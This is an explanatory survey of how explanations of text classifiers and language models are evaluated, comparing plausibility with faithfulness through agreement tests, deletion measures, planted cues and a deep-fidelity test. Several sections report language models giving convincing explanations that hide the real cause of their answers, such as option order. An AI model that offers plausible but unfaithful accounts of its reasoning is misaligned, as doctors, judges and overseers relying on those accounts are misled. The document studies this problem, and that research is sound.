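Jacovi and Goldberg concluded in 2020 that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They reasoned that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also ruled out comparisons with words that people have marked as important, since those marks reflect what a model *should* use. They worried most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it.

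Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, objected to plausibility as a design goal because it leads to systems built to persuade readers rather than help them understand the decision. They imagine a review that praises a film about the history of Iran but says the reviewer was disappointed that it was so short. A classifier labels the review negative mainly because of the word "Iran", and would label it positive if the film were about Hawaii. If the explanation component has learned to imitate human highlights, it will mark "disappointed" instead, so the reader will see an understandable mistake and not learn about the bias against the word "Iran".

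*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against using plausibility to judge explainable AI (XAI) methods, even when their explanations are reasonably faithful. It cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most popular of 12 criteria. The paper argues that every model makes some errors, that some of these will come with convincing explanations, and that choosing the method with the most plausible explanations makes such cases more common. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, people can't tell which predictions to reject. In the 2019 study, for example, LIME's words persuaded people of wrong predictions nearly as often as right ones.

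The paper's remedy is to reward plausibility only when the model's prediction is correct, so that explanations of wrong predictions look bad. This could help users, but it does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described a counterexample, in which a heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap, even though its highlights do not reflect how the model made its predictions. The 2023 paper excludes such cases by assuming that explanations are faithful, so faithfulness still needs a separate test.

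The problem is worse when language models explain their own answers. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, point out that these models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, both of which favour coherent, convincing text. The models' explanations therefore tend to sound reasonable whether or not they are accurate. Agarwal et al. argue that the balance between faithfulness and plausibility should depend on how the explanation will be used, and that unfaithful explanations are especially dangerous where a doctor might accept them without checking.

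Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe such explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation helps people to act well, but they insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They also suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. The two positions are compatible if the person can check the argument without relying on the model. For example, a doctor can check whether a patient has a symptom mentioned in the argument, but not whether that symptom determined the model's diagnosis.

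### What agreement can still show

Agreement tests measure whether people understand a display. Suppose researchers know from a network's weights that a filter supports Business, but participants who see the filter's word cloud choose Sports. If the phrases in the cloud are about business, the display has failed to communicate the filter's class, even if it is faithful to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg examined models with two parts, one that highlights some of the words and one that predicts the class from the highlighted words alone. Such highlights usually count as faithful because the second part sees nothing else. But when the researchers trained another network on only the positions of the highlights, without the words, it predicted the models' decisions on AG-News articles 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The pattern of highlights therefore contained information that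 a reader looking at the words would miss, though this doesn't prove that the models passed information through the pattern.

Agreement can also show that a model relies on sensible evidence, provided that researchers have already established faithfulness by other means. In the small convolutional classifiers, they can read the links between filters and classes from the final layer's weights. The score of over 97% for matching word clouds to classes therefore shows that the news network's strongest links are mostly ones that people would have chosen. That conclusion depends on the network's simple final layer. The same score for words chosen by LIME would not show whether the classifier relied on them.

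Sometimes an explanation only needs to justify a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure in which the model first classifies the whole text, a second component then selects some of the words, and the model must reach the same decision from those words alone. In the headline above, "goal" and "coach" would pass, since the model gives Sports a probability of 57% from those two words. They justify the decision even though they omit the model's main reason for it. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this limit and claim only that the selected words support the decision.

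Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as complementary qualities. A defender of agreement tests might think these replies should be read the same way, since they make agreement useful without treating it as a measure of whether an explanation is true of the model.

### Persuading people and persuading AI judges

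People often stop looking once they have an explanation that seems good enough. *Sensible AI* (2022) takes this idea from the organisational theorist Karl Weick and applies it to AI. A radiologist who sees a plausible heatmap may not examine it closely enough to notice that the model relies on an accidental pattern. The 2023 paper on plausibility describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

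Researchers increasingly use AI models in place of human judges, but the models can be persuaded too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then asked again with an explanation supporting the answer. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

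| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as arguments built with 41 persuasion techniques. The judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, so average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and hardly reflected the change.

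Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept. With $z$ as the function that converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

$$d' = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{right rejected})$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{right rejected})\big]$$

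Ordinary justifications made the judges more lenient, lowering $c$ by 0.39 on average, but did not clearly change $d'$, their ability to tell the answers apart. Generic text that offered no support for the answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter, so the leniency probably came from the content of the explanations.

The effect was strongest in the open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But the instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0, so researchers would have to check each judge separately.

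These judges assessed answers to questions about images, not whether a word supports a class. Still, the results suggest that a model standing in for participants could approve coherent explanations too readily. Even a judge without this weakness, like a person, could not detect that the classifier depends on Norden Press unless it could run the classifier.

### When explanations help people decide

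*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports a more encouraging result. Its 705 participants each classified ten items, either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or birds as one of two kinds of sparrow. The model was right on eight of the ten. It first detected six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and then predicted the class from them with logistic regression. Participants received one of four levels of support, and these are the shares of items they classified correctly:

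| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people were more accurate when they saw the concepts than when they had no support, but not significantly more accurate than when they saw only the predicted class. The concepts helped most with emails the model had misclassified. People who saw the concepts were right on 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class. The explanations seem to have helped people resist the model's errors, perhaps because readers can check whether an email pressures them to answer quickly.

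Some participants could change a concept and see the new prediction. On birds, they were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. Part of this gap may be because more motivated people chose to experiment. About a third never changed anything, and leaving them out raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than that of the group that saw only the predicted class. Excluding such participants made no difference for emails, where the concepts were more subjective.

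Better decisions alone would not show that these explanations were faithful, as the punctuation heatmap illustrates. In this study, the model's design guarantees the link from concepts to class, but not that the part meant to detect "striped chest" responds to stripes on the chest.

### Deleting the words an explanation names

To test faithfulness, researchers have to run the model. The simplest way is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared this test with human answers. One measure was the share of a text's words that had to go, in order of importance, before the predicted class changed. The other, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the fall in the predicted class's probability:

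$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability for the original text, $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and the angle brackets average over texts. Nguyen set $K$ to 10.

In the human test, crowdworkers saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. Five people judged each explanation. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, and the classifier was a small neural network.

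| How the words were chosen | Reviews: words deleted | Reviews: people right | Posts: words deleted | Posts: people right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 52% | 88.8% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7% | 80% | 53.3% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% | 85% | 25.9% | 76% |
| Effect of removing each word | 6.4% | 87% | 26.6% | 74% |
| Gradient | 6.4% | 85% | 22.3% | 79% |

Random words do worst on both tests, but the human test is much less sensitive. On the newsgroup posts, giving LIME ten times as many samples halved the number of words that had to be removed, but raised the share of people who guessed correctly by only two percentage points.

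For individual explanations, Nguyen found correlations the paper calls moderate between the deletion measures and the share of people who correctly guessed the classifier's prediction. On film reviews, the correlation with AOPC, one of these measures, was about 0.15 when the classifier was right, and 0.29 or 0.37 when it was wrong, depending on the type of error. People can often guess a correct prediction from the review itself, so the highlighted words matter more when the classifier is wrong. With only five answers per explanation, chance must also have weakened the correlations.

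For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was negative (−0.16). Nguyen suggests that the classifier had picked up accidental cues that confused people. In one case, the highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "proofs". The post came from the atheism group, and most people guessed that the classifier had chosen atheism. It had chosen Christianity, because all the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity group's posts. The words were real evidence for the classifier, like "Norden Press" in the headline, but most people did not see them as evidence for Christianity.

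Deletion favours methods that rank words by the effect of deleting them, and it can miss a word's influence when another word in the text would have been enough for the same prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that large language models may keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, refuse to answer when the text is garbled, or change their answer because of a missing comma. Replacing a word with a similar one, such as one agency's name with another's, avoids some of these problems because the text still reads naturally.

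### Predicting what the model will do next

People can help test faithfulness by predicting the model's behaviour, if researchers then check those predictions against the model. The test works best on changed inputs. Suppose participants study one of the two explanations of the Norden Press headline, then see the headline without the agency's name. Those who read that "goal" and "coach" were the reasons will predict Sports and be wrong. Those who read about the agency have a reason to predict that the class will change.

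On the original headline, both groups would say Sports, so the test would not separate them. Nguyen's results show the same difficulty in practice. People saw whole newsgroup posts with ten words highlighted. On one group of correctly classified posts, they guessed correctly 66% of the time when the highlighted words were random and 65% when they were the words whose removal mattered most.

Nguyen deliberately made explanations worse by replacing eight of the gradient method's ten words for each film review with random words. AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04. On positive reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, people guessed right 74% of the time, down from 94%. People's predictions therefore do respond to the quality of an explanation, but people can still infer a lot from the text when most of the words are random.

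Users can run a similar check in the interface that lets them change concepts. If they switch off "striped chest" and the predicted species stays the same, that concept alone did not determine the prediction.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can also test explanations on a classifier they have trained to use a known feature. For example, they might add the name of an invented agency to most of the Sports articles in a training set, train a classifier, and confirm that adding the name to other articles moves the prediction towards Sports. A faithful explanation of a prediction that the name has moved in this way should rank the name highly. This test needs no participants, so their expectations can't influence the result.

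For language models, researchers can plant the cue in the prompt. In a 2023 experiment described by Agarwal and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues began prompts with solved multiple-choice questions, reordering the options so that the correct answer was always first. On the new question that followed, the model's answers shifted towards wrong options, and its explanations changed to support them. An explanation that supports the first option on its merits omits the influence of the reordered examples.

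In another example, the position of the options affected a model's answer when it was asked whether it was plausible that the footballer David Silva took a throw-in. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose it and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which was now "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. Either explanation could convince someone who saw only that one.

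A linear classifier's weights show what each word contributes, so explanations of it can be checked without planting a cue. Nguyen used one to check LIME. With 5,000 samples, LIME's words achieved 99% of the best possible AOPC on film reviews and 91% on newsgroup posts. With 500 samples, the figures were 85% and 79%. Success on a model whose workings are known is only indirect evidence about a larger network, which may rely on combinations of words that no single-word explanation can express.

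### The deep-fidelity test

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* introduces a deep-fidelity test for explanations with several layers. A network can reach the same output by different internal routes, so Albini and colleagues objected to the common assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Their test requires similar explanations only when the internal values are also similar.

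To make pairs of similar inputs, they translated texts into French and back, added noise to images, and changed one column in tables about reoffending. They counted two outputs as similar if the predicted probability changed by less than 5%. The difference between two lists of internal values, $x$ and $x'$, was

$$d(x, x') = \frac{2\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_1}{\lVert x'\rVert_1 + \lVert x\rVert_1}$$

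where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the numbers. Even for pairs with similar outputs, internal values differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average, depending on the network. When Albini and colleagues kept only pairs whose internal values differed by less than 20%, the average difference between the explanations' strengths fell by 32.2% to 55.8%.

This test does use the model, but it is easy to pass. An explanation that gave every filter the same strength on every input would be perfectly consistent but useless. For the reoffending network, Albini and colleagues define strength as the size of the internal value, so the two are almost certain to move together. Strengths also have no sign, so swapping every support for an attack would leave the result unchanged, even though participants in the human study had to judge support and attack. Deletion would reveal the swap, because removing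 a supporter and removing an attacker should move the score in opposite directions.

### What each combination of results allows

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | People can use the explanation to understand the model, and the model uses evidence they consider sensible. | The words may be worth checking as reasons for the decision, but nobody should use them to audit or repair the model. |
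| Low agreement | The model, the display or people's knowledge needs investigation, and the explanation should stay. | The explanation gives no reason to trust or distrust the model, and researchers should try another method. |

Sensible evidence can still hide a problem, such as the gender information in "she supervises nursing students".

When a faithful explanation gets low agreement, the right response depends on the setting. Removing Norden Press from the classifier's evidence makes sense if the agency's coverage might change. The pneumonia rule about asthma was true of both the model and the hospital records, but using it to decide whom to admit was still dangerous.

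An unfaithful explanation that people agree with does the most damage when someone relies on it to find faults. An editor who reads "goal" and "coach" will see nothing to fix, whereas a list of random words would at least make them suspect a problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful everywhere. Nguyen's results support this, since LIME with 500 samples was much less faithful to the same network than LIME with 5,000, and both were more faithful on film reviews than on newsgroup posts.
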